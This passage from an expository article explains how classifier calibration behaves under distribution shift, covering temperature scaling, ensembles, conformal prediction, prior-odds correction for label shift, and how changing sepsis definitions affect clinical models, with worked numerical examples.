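Roschewitz and colleagues saw such a trade-off on five of the eight tasks. The textures also carry no information about how much accuracy will fall on a particular scanner, so the new T can match the size of the shift only by chance.

Two other approaches worked more reliably. One was to fine-tune a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of data) for the task. These models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the team used. After a further comparison, the team attributed the improvement to the earlier training rather than to the models' size.

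The other method was to average three models. Ensembles were better calibrated than their members, especially when the team applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence when members disagree, so a higher temperature can lower it too far. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models with ordinary temperature scaling gave the best results overall.

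### A temperature fitted to clear images

Foundation models do not always stay so well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial images. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a simple linear classifier on its output, and then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images.

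| Encoders | ECE on clear images | ECE under level 3 cloud | The same after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Trained on general images | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Across all encoders, average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under level 3 cloud and 15% under level 5. Temperature scaling could not correct for this because confidence on clear images was already about right. The best temperature for those images was therefore probably close to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

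Ensembles helped less here than in the work of Roschewitz and colleagues. For one encoder, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5. The five members were linear classifiers on top of the same encoder, so their predictions may have been too similar. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it to about 0.108 on clear images.

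The results also conflict with the idea that good calibration on familiar images predicts good calibration elsewhere. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clear images and again under level 3 cloud, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. Minderer and colleagues had compared old and new model families with large differences in calibration, whereas these encoders had nearly equal calibration on clear images and lost most of their accuracy under cloud. The clouds were simulated, though, and the team did not fine-tune the encoders, so the figures may not apply to other setups.

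A single temperature can still work if the analyst fits it to the new data. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) analyses networks that classify the members of a linked dataset, such as papers connected by citations. Let t be the log-odds of the network's confidence, and let σ convert log-odds into a probability. In a simplified model of such networks, confidence stays at σ(t) after the shift, but accuracy becomes σ(κt) for some κ. Setting the temperature T to 1/κ then restores calibration exactly. In the scanner example, a confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and an accuracy of 75% has log-odds of 1.10, so κ is 0.5 and the right temperature is 2.

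κ depends on accuracy in the new data, and measuring that accuracy normally requires labels. Bahi tried to estimate the accuracy without labels. The method halved the calibration gap on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets, even though a temperature chosen with the true accuracy restored calibration on all five.

### Language models that state their confidence

A language model can output a probability that its own answer is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models to do this, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model outputs one probability before it reasons about a question and another after it has answered. During training, the team sampled several answers to each question. They rewarded the model when the first probability was close to the share of these answers that were correct, and when the second was close to 1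 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

All the training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The team tested the second probability on new mathematics problems, difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). "Before" refers to the model before calibration training.

| Test set | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE before | 7B ECE after | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE before | 30B ECE after |
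|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 |

On GPQA and TriviaQA, much of the improvement carried over to subjects that the calibration training did not cover, and *CALIBER* had a lower ECE than every other training method in the comparison. Swapping the two training targets raised the ECE on all three unfamiliar sets for both models.

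On SimpleQA, however, only about 5% of the answers were correct, and the ECE remained very high. If the stated probabilities were too high across the whole range, they averaged about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. A model that stated 5% every time would have had an ECE near zero. A plausible explanation is that the models learned their confidence on mathematics problems that they got right about 80% of the time. For the larger model, a rival method had a slightly lower ECE on SimpleQA (0.374), but it was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUC 0.60 against 0.67).

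### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model's probabilities are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, one option is abstention, which means withholding the prediction and sending the case to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence is low, but this fails when the model is confidently wrong. In the satellite study, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clear images, but the benefit nearly disappeared as the corruption became severe.

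Distance-based detectors ignore the confidence and measure how far an input is from the training data. They usually work with the numbers inside the network rather than the raw input. One version takes the distance to the nearest training case. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely each feature normally varies:

D²(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the network's internal description of the input, μ_c is the average description of class c, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If the blood marker had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in both classes, a reading of 20 would be 47.5 standard deviations away. The detector would flag it, although the network gave it a probability of 99.98%.

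The analyst still has to choose a threshold for the detector. A common choice flags 5% of familiar cases, which fixes the rate of false alarms. The share of unfamiliar cases the detector catches depends on what those cases look like, and the analyst cannot learn that from the old data.

Density-based detectors estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag those with a low density. They can fail when inputs have many features. Suppose each patient has 1,000 independent measurements, all normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of a patient's measurements will almost always add up to roughly 1,000. An input of all zeros is therefore unlike any real patient, yet it has the highest density. A Mahalanobis detector centred on the average would also accept it, because its distance from the average is zero. Hein and colleagues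 cite studies in which generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data, assigned high densities to inputs from outside that distribution.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the errors a classifier makes on familiar inputs and flag some of its correct predictions. Suppose a classifier mislabels 90 of 900 familiar images and 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Abstaining on every unfamiliar image avoids 40 errors, but it also discards 60 correct predictions and leaves the other 90 errors. The error rate falls from 13% to 10%. If the unfamiliar images differed only in some harmless way, such as a logo in the corner, their error rate might also be 10%, and abstaining on them would not lower the overall rate.

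Abstention can damage calibration among the cases that remain. Recall the 300 patients with a score of 30%, where 15 of the 150 younger patients and 75 of the 150 older ones were ill. Suppose a detector rejects 50 of the older patients as unusual, and 25 of those are ill. Of the 250 patients left, 65 are ill, so the observed rate falls to 26% while their score is still 30%. The hospital would have to recalibrate the scores using only patients that the detector accepts.

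### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a separate set of labelled calibration cases:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score that is high when the true label looks unlikely to the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true label.
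2. Sort the scores. With n cases and a permitted error rate of α, take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 cases and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have, and include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with a 10% risk gets the set {healthy}. A patient with a 30% risk gets {healthy, ill}, which means the method cannot rule out either label.

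The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the model, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when placed among the 99 calibration scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. (Ties can only increase the coverage.) If the new patient comes from a different population, high scores may be more common, and this argument no longer holds.

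The 90% is also an average over the whole population. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has memorised its training cases, which make up 90% of the population. Prediction sets that are right for all of these cases and wrong for all the others still reach 90% coverage. With a finite sample, an analyst generally cannot guarantee the rate for every combination of features without making strong assumptions or accepting sets too large to be useful.

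Weighted conformal prediction adapts the method to covariate shift. It weights each calibration case by the density ratio w(x) and chooses the smallest threshold q for which

Σ_{i: s_i ≤ q} w(x_i) / (Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α

where s_i is the score of calibration case i. With the correct ratio, this restores the coverage guarantee under the same conditions as reweighting. The analyst again needs unlabelled cases from the new population, but no labels.

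When the old data contain very little about a patient, the method returns every label. In the earlier reweighting example, patients over 80 made up 1 in 1,000 of the patients in the old data, and each had a weight of 200. With 1,000 calibration patients, one of them over 80, the weights add up to about 1,000. For a new patient over 80, the calibration patients hold only 1,000/1,200, or 83%, of the total weight. No threshold can reach 90%, so the set must be {healthy, ill}. With 10,000 calibration patients, ten of them over 80, the calibration patients hold 98% of the weight, and the set can be smaller.

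Zhou and colleagues propose audited conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the type of shift and needs a small labelled sample from the new population but not the original training data. The analyst splits this sample in two and trains an audit model on one half to predict whether the old model's answer is correct. The audit model's inputs can include the distance from the training data, so it can learn when unfamiliarity leads to errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, its estimate becomes the probability of the old model's answer, and the other answer gets the remaining probability. The analyst then applies ordinary conformal prediction to the other half of the sample. Because those cases come from the new population, the average coverage holds for that population even if the audit model is poor.

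A second version guarantees coverage within groups defined by the audit model's estimate, such as cases where it is below 70%. For the groups that a perfect audit model would define, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the true group)

If α = 10% and an audit model misplaces 2% of cases, the guarantee falls from 90% to 79% for a true group that contains 20% of cases, and to 46% for one that contains 5%.

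Analysts can also require coverage within each class, for example that at least 90% of ill patients get a set that includes "ill". They calculate a separate threshold from each class's calibration cases. With α = 10%, each class needs at least nine cases. With fewer, its threshold is infinite and every set includes that class. Coverage within each class still holds under label shift, because if ill patients look the same as before, their scores have the same distribution however common the illness has become. A new scanner can break the guarantee by changing what ill patients' scans look like. Even when the guarantee holds, the share of patients with the set {ill} who are actually ill depends on how common the disease is.

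## When the outcome becomes more or less common

During a pneumonia outbreak, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than a patient with the same cough was a month earlier. A classifier trained on the earlier patients still returns the earlier probability. This problem is called label shift. If ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, and the hospital knows the new frequency of the disease, it can correct every score without retraining the model.

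### The prior-odds correction

Let π be the frequency of the outcome in the old population and π′ its frequency in the new one. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right compares how common the features x are among ill and healthy patients, and label shift leaves it unchanged. The second factor, the prior odds, becomes π′/(1 − π′). Therefore

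new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose the frequency of a disease (its prevalence) rises from 10% to 30%. The prior odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, so the multiplier is (3/7)/(1/9) = 3.86. A score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3.86 gives odds of 0.96, or a probability of 0.49.

Counting patients gives the same answer. If a calibrated classifier assigns one of three scores to each of 1,000 patients from before the rise and 1,000 from after it, then at every score the second group has three times as many ill patients and two ninths fewer healthy ones.

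| Score | Ill, before | Healthy, before | Ill, after | Healthy, after | Observed rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 760 | 120 | 591 | 17% |
| 20% | 30 | 120 | 90 | 93 | 49% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 90 | 16 | 85% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

This works as long as the original scores have ordinary calibration. Label shift preserves the distribution of the scores within each class, so the derivation also holds with f(x) in place of x. Under covariate shift, a model needs the stronger property of pointwise calibration to guarantee that it stays calibrated.

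On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, here ln 3.86 = 1.35. It requires an estimate of the new prevalence, and an imprecise estimate makes the corrected risks imprecise. If the hospital knows only that the prevalence is now between 20% and 40%, patients with a score of 20% have a risk between 36% and 60%. For this reason, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating clinical models over a range of plausible prevalences.

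### Why the AUC does not change

The correction raises every score but keeps their order, so it cannot change the AUC. The rise in prevalence does not change it either, because the AUC compares a random ill patient with a random healthy one, regardless of how many there are of each. In the example, the AUC is 0.74 before and after the rise. The share of ill patients above any threshold (the sensitivity) and the share of healthy patients at or below it (the specificity) also stay the same.

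Meanwhile, the ECE of the uncorrected scores rises from 0 to 0.16. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not detect this change. A doctor who treats patients above a risk of 35% would send home everyone with a score of 20%, although 49% of them are ill. As Flores and colleagues explain, the AUC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, and the scores in use may be far from calibrated.

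### Predicting causes and predicting effects

Whether a new mix of patients damages calibration or discrimination may depend on the direction of cause and effect. Van Amsterdam defines a change in the mix as a change in how common the causes are, with no change in the process that turns causes into effects.

A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. When the patient population changes, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Under this label shift, the model keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. A prognostic model usually predicts a later effect from present causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. A change in its patient population is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. If the model's predictions matched the true risk at every value of X, they stay calibrated for values of X found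 in the original population. Its discrimination usually changes, because the new patients' risks may be closer together or further apart.

In a third arrangement, the features and the outcome share a cause. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so a model that predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers can lose both properties when the number of smokers changes.

If a diagnostic model has the same AUC and calibration in two hospitals, their patients were probably too similar to test the model properly. If the AUC is the same but the calibration differs, that is better evidence that the disease has the same symptoms in both places.

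Van Amsterdam tested the theory on a public registry of cardiovascular models, which had the necessary data for 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, he calculated the relative change in the part of the AUC above 0.5. For example, a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 is a change of −17%. The variance of this change was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

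The direction agrees with the theory, but the test included only 16 validations of 11 diagnostic models. The registry has no calibration data, so the test covers only discrimination. The labels are also crude, since many diagnostic models include risk factors such as age, which are not effects of the disease. Systematic reviews have also found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests vary with prevalence, which would not happen under pure label shift.

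### Estimating the new frequency without labels

A hospital often learns the true diagnoses late, or only for some patients. Under label shift, it can still estimate the new prevalence from the scores alone, but not by averaging them. In the example, the average score rises from 10% to only 13.6% when the prevalence rises to 30%.

Counting the patients whom the classifier flags as ill is no better. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model from August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and because it learned from data in which pneumonia was rare, the true rate may be higher still. Their method corrects the count with the classifier's known error rates. The old labelled data show how often it flags ill patients (the true positive rate, or TPR) and healthy ones (the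 false positive rate, or FPR). Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, so the share q of new patients that it flags must be

q = π′ × TPR + (1 − π′) × FPR

and therefore

π′ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the hospital flags every patient who scores 20% or more. In the old data, it flagged 60 of the 100 ill patients (60%) and 140 of the 900 healthy ones (15.6%). It now flags 28.9% of patients, so the estimated share who are ill is (0.289 − 0.156)/(0.6 − 0.156), or 30%, which is correct.

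With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations, C w = μ. Each entry of the confusion matrix C is the share of old cases with a given predicted class and a given true class, μ lists the share of new cases with each predicted class, and w is the ratio of new to old frequency for each true class. The analyst inverts C to find w. This works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it uses only the predicted classes. It fails if the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, since C then has no inverse. A weak classifier gives unstable estimates. If it flagged 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of new patients flagged would become an error of 10 points in the estimated prevalence.

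Another method uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every new patient's score with the prior-odds formula, using the current guess for the new prevalence.
2. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the next guess.

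In the example, EM starts from the old prevalence of 10%, and its next four estimates are 13.6%, 16.9%, 19.7% and 22.0%. After about 20 rounds, the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of 30%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood is concave, so EM converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate rather than a lower peak.

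### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM converges to the right prevalence only if the scores were right in the old population. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, work out the error for a classifier that returns only two scores. Suppose both classes were equally common in the old data, the classifier is right for a share p of the cases in each class, and it always gives its predicted class the probability s. If the true new prevalence is π′, then with unlimited data EM's estimate is wrong by

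|(1 − 2π′)(s − p) / (2s − 1)|

The paper states the error for the ratios of new to old frequency, which makes it four times as large. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time but gives its predictions a probability of 90%, and the prevalence falls from 50% to 20%. It flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the new patients. A score of 90% implies that it wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, but it flags 20%. EM therefore counts too many of the flagged patients as ill and estimates the prevalence at 27.5%. More patients would not correct the estimate, but recalibrating the score to 80% would give exactly 20%. The confusion-matrix method gives 20% with or without recalibration.

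Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges to the truth as the sample grows if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. With more than two classes, the whole list of probabilities has to be calibrated jointly, not just each class's probability separately. In their experiments, EM with recalibrated scores had a mean squared error up to ten times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method. They attribute the difference to the information lost when the confusion matrix keeps only the predicted class. In the hospital's example, scores of 20% and 60% count equally as flags.

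A newer method tries to make do with weaker calibration. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, build up the estimate one case at a time:

1. Find the class that the classifier recognises least often in labelled data. If it recognises 80% of that class, accept the predicted labels for the 80% of new cases with the highest confidence.
2. Count these labels to get a first estimate of the new frequencies.
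3. Take the remaining cases in order of confidence, highest first. Correct each case's probabilities with the current frequencies, assign it to the most probable class, and update the count.
4. Correct all the cases once more with the final frequencies, and count the most probable classes again.

The method uses only the most probable class for each case, so the exact probabilities matter less than in EM. The team tested it on photographs and handwritten digits, with ten classes in each dataset, and changed the class frequencies at random 50 times for each strength of shift. The table gives, in thousandths, the mean squared error of the estimated frequency ratios for photographs under extreme shifts, with 2,500 labelled cases for calibration.

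| Recalibration | Confusion matrix | EM | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature scaling plus a constant for each class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| A multiplier and a constant for each class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The constants serve the same purpose as the constant in Platt scaling. Without them, the confusion-matrix method was the best choice under extreme shifts. The incremental update had the lowest error once they were included, although its advantage over EM was much smaller than the benefit of recalibration. But on the digits with plain temperature scaling, the incremental update was worse than EM at every strength of shift and every sample size.

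Correcting the probabilities with a good estimate of the new class frequencies did not always improve decisions. Under extreme shifts, the correction slightly raised accuracy but clearly lowered the share of cases recognised, averaged across classes. Suppose the prevalence of a disease falls from 10% to 1%. The correction turns a score of 60% into 12%, so a rule that picks the more probable class no longer flags those patients. The rule makes fewer mistakes overall but misses more of the people who are ill. If missing a case does serious harm, the hospital should keep the corrected probabilities and lower the threshold for flagging a patient.

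### Training samples with artificial disease rates

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes that label shift arises even more often from training samples that over-represent a rare class than from changes in the disease itself. Researchers may recruit a fixed number of ill and healthy people, as in a case-control study, or duplicate and simulate rare cases to balance the classes. The old prevalence in the formula then has to be the prevalence in the training sample.

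Kawasaki disease inflames children's blood vessels, and some children develop large aneurysms in the coronary arteries. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict these aneurysms at a hospital in Suzhou, where 2.4% of patients had them, and tested it at another in Fuzhou, where 9.7% did. The model predicted nearly five times as many cases in Fuzhou as occurred (a ratio of observed to expected cases of 0.21), although a model calibrated in Suzhou should have predicted too few.

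The miscalibration came from oversampling, which had raised the share of positive cases in the training data from 2.4% to 49%. By the prior-odds formula, a raw score of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 2.4% in Suzhou and 10% in Fuzhou. The paper's discussion attributes the miscalibration in Fuzhou to the difference in incidence between the cities, but that difference alone would have made the predictions too low.

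The team then recalibrated the model in Fuzhou by adding one constant to the log-odds. The ratio of observed to expected cases became 1.00 and the AUC stayed at 0.689. Neither result is independent evidence that the recalibration worked, because the team fitted the constant to the same 443 patients and adding a constant cannot change the AUC. The calibration slope stayed at about 0.7, and the model still overestimated risks above 20%. Its Brier score improved from 0.241 to 0.089, but giving every child in Fuzhou the same 9.7% risk would have scored 0.088.

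Agha, Yasin and AlShamsi (2025), in *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, compared 53 intensive-care patients who had sepsis with 104 outpatients who had no sign of infection. The prevalence of 33.8% was therefore a result of the design. In emergency departments, the team puts it at 5% to 15% among patients with suspected infection. The test had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 91.3%. If those rates carried over, Bayes' rule would give these chances that a patient with a positive test has sepsis:

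| Prevalence | Chance of sepsis after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 33.8% (the study) | 84% |
| 15% | 64% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 2% | 17% |

The paper reports 87% for its own sample, which does not quite match its sensitivity and specificity. The team also found very poor calibration, with a slope of −0.06, and attributed it to the artificial prevalence. But they measured the slope in the same sample, where the prevalence had not changed, so label shift cannot explain it. A slope near zero is also hard to reconcile with the reported AUC of 0.94. The printed model is a plain sum of three logarithms, which is not generally a probability.

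### Where the correction fails

The formula cannot account for a class that was absent from the training data. Lipton and colleagues explicitly assume that every class in the new population also occurs in the old one. Suppose a classifier chooses between influenza and the common cold, and a new virus resembling influenza begins to spread. The estimated frequencies of influenza and colds still add up to 100%, so the methods above would probably show a rise in influenza. The correction would then raise the influenza scores of patients who have the new virus.

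A change in how severely ill the patients are also breaks the assumption, because P(X | Y = 1) changes. In the sepsis study, 72% of cases had septic shock. The average score was 0.621 for cases with shock and 0.398 for those without, and the threshold for a positive test was 0.485. An emergency department would see more of the milder cases, and its patients without sepsis would include people with other infections instead of healthy outpatients. Agha and colleagues estimate that sensitivity there would fall to between 58% and 74% and specificity to between 66% and 81%. At a prevalence of 5%, only about 8% to 17% of patients who tested positive would then have sepsis, instead of 35%.

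Milder cases also distort the prevalence estimate. If the hospital's classifier flagged only 40% of ill patients instead of 60%, it would flag 22.9% of all patients at a prevalence of 30%. The confusion-matrix formula would still use the old 60% and give an estimated prevalence of 16.5%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses and estimating how common each subclass has become, again without labels. This can help if mild and severe cases each look the same as before and only their proportions change, but it requires examples of both in the training data.

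The inputs may also change for reasons other than the disease. If a new scanner alters the images of ill and healthy patients, P(X | Y) changes and the old error rates no longer apply. Correcting for prevalence can also make accurate scores wrong. Suppose a model with pointwise calibration uses age as well as symptoms, and the prevalence rises from 10% to 30% only because the patients are older. If the risk at each age and the symptoms of the disease are unchanged, the model's scores already account for the older patients, so multiplying the odds by 3.86 would count age twice.

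Unlabelled data may not show which kind of shift has occurred. After prevalence rose in the first example, about 71% of patients had a score of 5%, 18% had a score of 20% and 11% had a score of 60%. These shares are consistent with label shift and a prevalence of 30%. They are equally consistent with covariate shift if the original scores are still correct, but the prevalence is then only 13.6%. A patient with a score of 20% has a 49% risk under label shift and a 20% risk under covariate shift. The hospital could distinguish the two by checking the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients, of whom about 30 would be ill under label shift and about 14 under covariate shift.

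## When the criteria for the diagnosis change

The recorded frequency of a disease can also rise because doctors have changed the criteria for diagnosing it. Some patients now get a different diagnosis for the same symptoms and test results. A score of 20% still gives the chance of meeting the old criteria, not the new ones.

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 patients a score of 20% and another 1,000 a score of 60%. New criteria then extend the diagnosis to milder cases. Most of these cases have low scores, because the classifier learned to recognise the severe form.

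| Score | Patients | Ill, old criteria | Ill, new criteria | New rate | Prior-odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 380 | 38% | 27% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 620 | 62% | 69% |
| All | 2,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 50% | 48% |

The prevalence rises from 40% to 50%, so the prior-odds correction multiplies the odds by 1.5. The corrected probability is 11 points too low for patients who scored 20% and 7 points too high for those who scored 60%. The correction lowers the ECE only from 0.10 to 0.09, and it makes the prediction for patients who scored 60% less accurate.

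### Why a new definition is not label shift

Let p be the old rate at some score, and let a be the share of previously healthy patients with that score who now count as ill. If the new criteria only add cases, then

new rate = p + (1 − p) a

In the example, a is 180/800, or 22.5%, at the lower score and 20/400, or 5%, at the higher one. Multiplying the odds by m amounts to assuming that

a = (m − 1) p / (1 − p + m p)

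With m = 1.5, this gives 9% at the lower score and 23% at the higher one. The correction assumes that the new cases look like the old ones, so it places them mainly among patients with high scores.

That assumption can't be exactly right when the patients are the same. The distribution of features is a mixture of the two classes:

P(X) = π P(X | Y = 1) + (1 − π) P(X | Y = 0)

A new definition changes the prevalence π but not the distribution of patients' features, P(X). If the feature distribution within each class also stayed the same, changing π would change P(X), unless ill and healthy patients had identical distributions to begin with. The distribution must therefore change in at least one class, which violates the label shift assumption.

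The methods that estimate prevalence from unlabelled scores can't detect the change either. Every patient has the same score as before, so both EM and the confusion-matrix method still return 40%. The hospital can detect the change only by collecting diagnoses made under the new criteria or by reading the new guideline.

The AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.62 because many of the new cases have the lower score. Under label shift, the AUC would have stayed the same.

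### One sepsis model under three definitions

Sepsis is organ dysfunction that results from the body's response to an infection. No single test identifies it, so researchers rely on rules, which have changed several times. Definitions from 1991 and 2001 required an infection and signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and used "severe sepsis" for cases with organ dysfunction. The third consensus definition, Sepsis-3, dropped that term in 2016 and made organ dysfunction a requirement.

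The older rules remained in use. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 studies, of which 12 used labels related to the 2001 definition, nine used Sepsis-3 and one relied on clinicians' own judgement. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6% across the studies, partly because some researchers had left out healthy patients to balance the classes.

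*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three current definitions of sepsis to the same patients. It evaluated version 2 of a sepsis model from the software company Epic, whose sepsis models are perhaps the most widely used machine learning models in health care. A hospital group based in Boston had trained this version on about 250,000 of its own hospital visits, labeled using the Sepsis-3 definition. Between March and August 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. The study covers 198,494 visits.

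The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots the share of flagged patients who are ill against the share of ill patients whom the model flags.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | Incidence | AUC | AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
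| Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

No set of probabilities could be calibrated for all three definitions, because the average prediction would have to be 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% at once.

A single multiplier could not convert one definition's risks into another's either. Of the patients the emergency department sent home, 374 met the Sepsis-3 criteria but only 6 met the ASE criteria. Of those it admitted, 4,328 met the Sepsis-3 criteria and 3,020 met the ASE criteria. To turn an ASE risk into a Sepsis-3 risk, the hospital would have to multiply the odds by about 62 for patients sent home and by about 1.5 for those admitted. The prior-odds correction, based on the overall incidences, would use 1.5 for everyone. The multipliers probably differ because ASE requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which patients who go home the same day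 would rarely have had in hospital.

The performance figures are harder to interpret because a random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the incidence, which gives Sepsis-3, the most common outcome, an advantage. SEP-1 has the highest AUPRC relative to incidence.

Part of the difference in AUC may come from timing. For each patient with sepsis, Dutta and colleagues used the highest score before sepsis began, and each definition places that onset at a different time. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival for ASE, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours for SEP-1, and the AUC rises in the same order. When the team instead checked each score against whether sepsis began within the next 8 hours, the gap between the AUCs for Sepsis-3 (0.84) and SEP-1 (0.86) was 0.02 instead of 0.05.

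The ECE values do not show that a new definition destroyed good calibration, because the model's scores were never meant as percentage risks. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the team divided them by 100 to calculate the ECE. If the scores were too high throughout their range, the ECE would equal the average score minus the incidence. In that case, all three definitions imply an average score of about 8%, so the differences in ECE may reflect only the differences in incidence. The study also compares the definitions at one time rather than following a model through a change of criteria.

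### Three readings of Sepsis-3

Two hospitals can adopt the same definition and still label patients differently. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and an increase of at least two points in the SOFA score, a measure of organ dysfunction, but it doesn't specify when sepsis begins. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compares three starting points that researchers use: the increase in SOFA, the suspicion of infection, and whichever comes first.

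They trained three kinds of model for each starting point, using a public database of intensive-care patients. The table shows the AUC for predicting sepsis six hours ahead.

| Model | Increase in SOFA | Suspicion of infection | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

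The trees had the highest AUC for every starting point. But someone who compared results across papers could conclude that the survival model was better, because its AUC with the most favourable starting point (0.844) is higher than the trees' AUC with the least favourable one (0.829).

Most of the variation came from which patients the study included. The team left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and this rule removed different patients for each starting point. When they used the strictest version of the rule throughout, the neural network's AUC varied by only 1.2 points instead of 6.3. The survival model's best result fell to 0.795, which was no longer higher than the trees' worst result.

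### When the ranking survives but calibration does not

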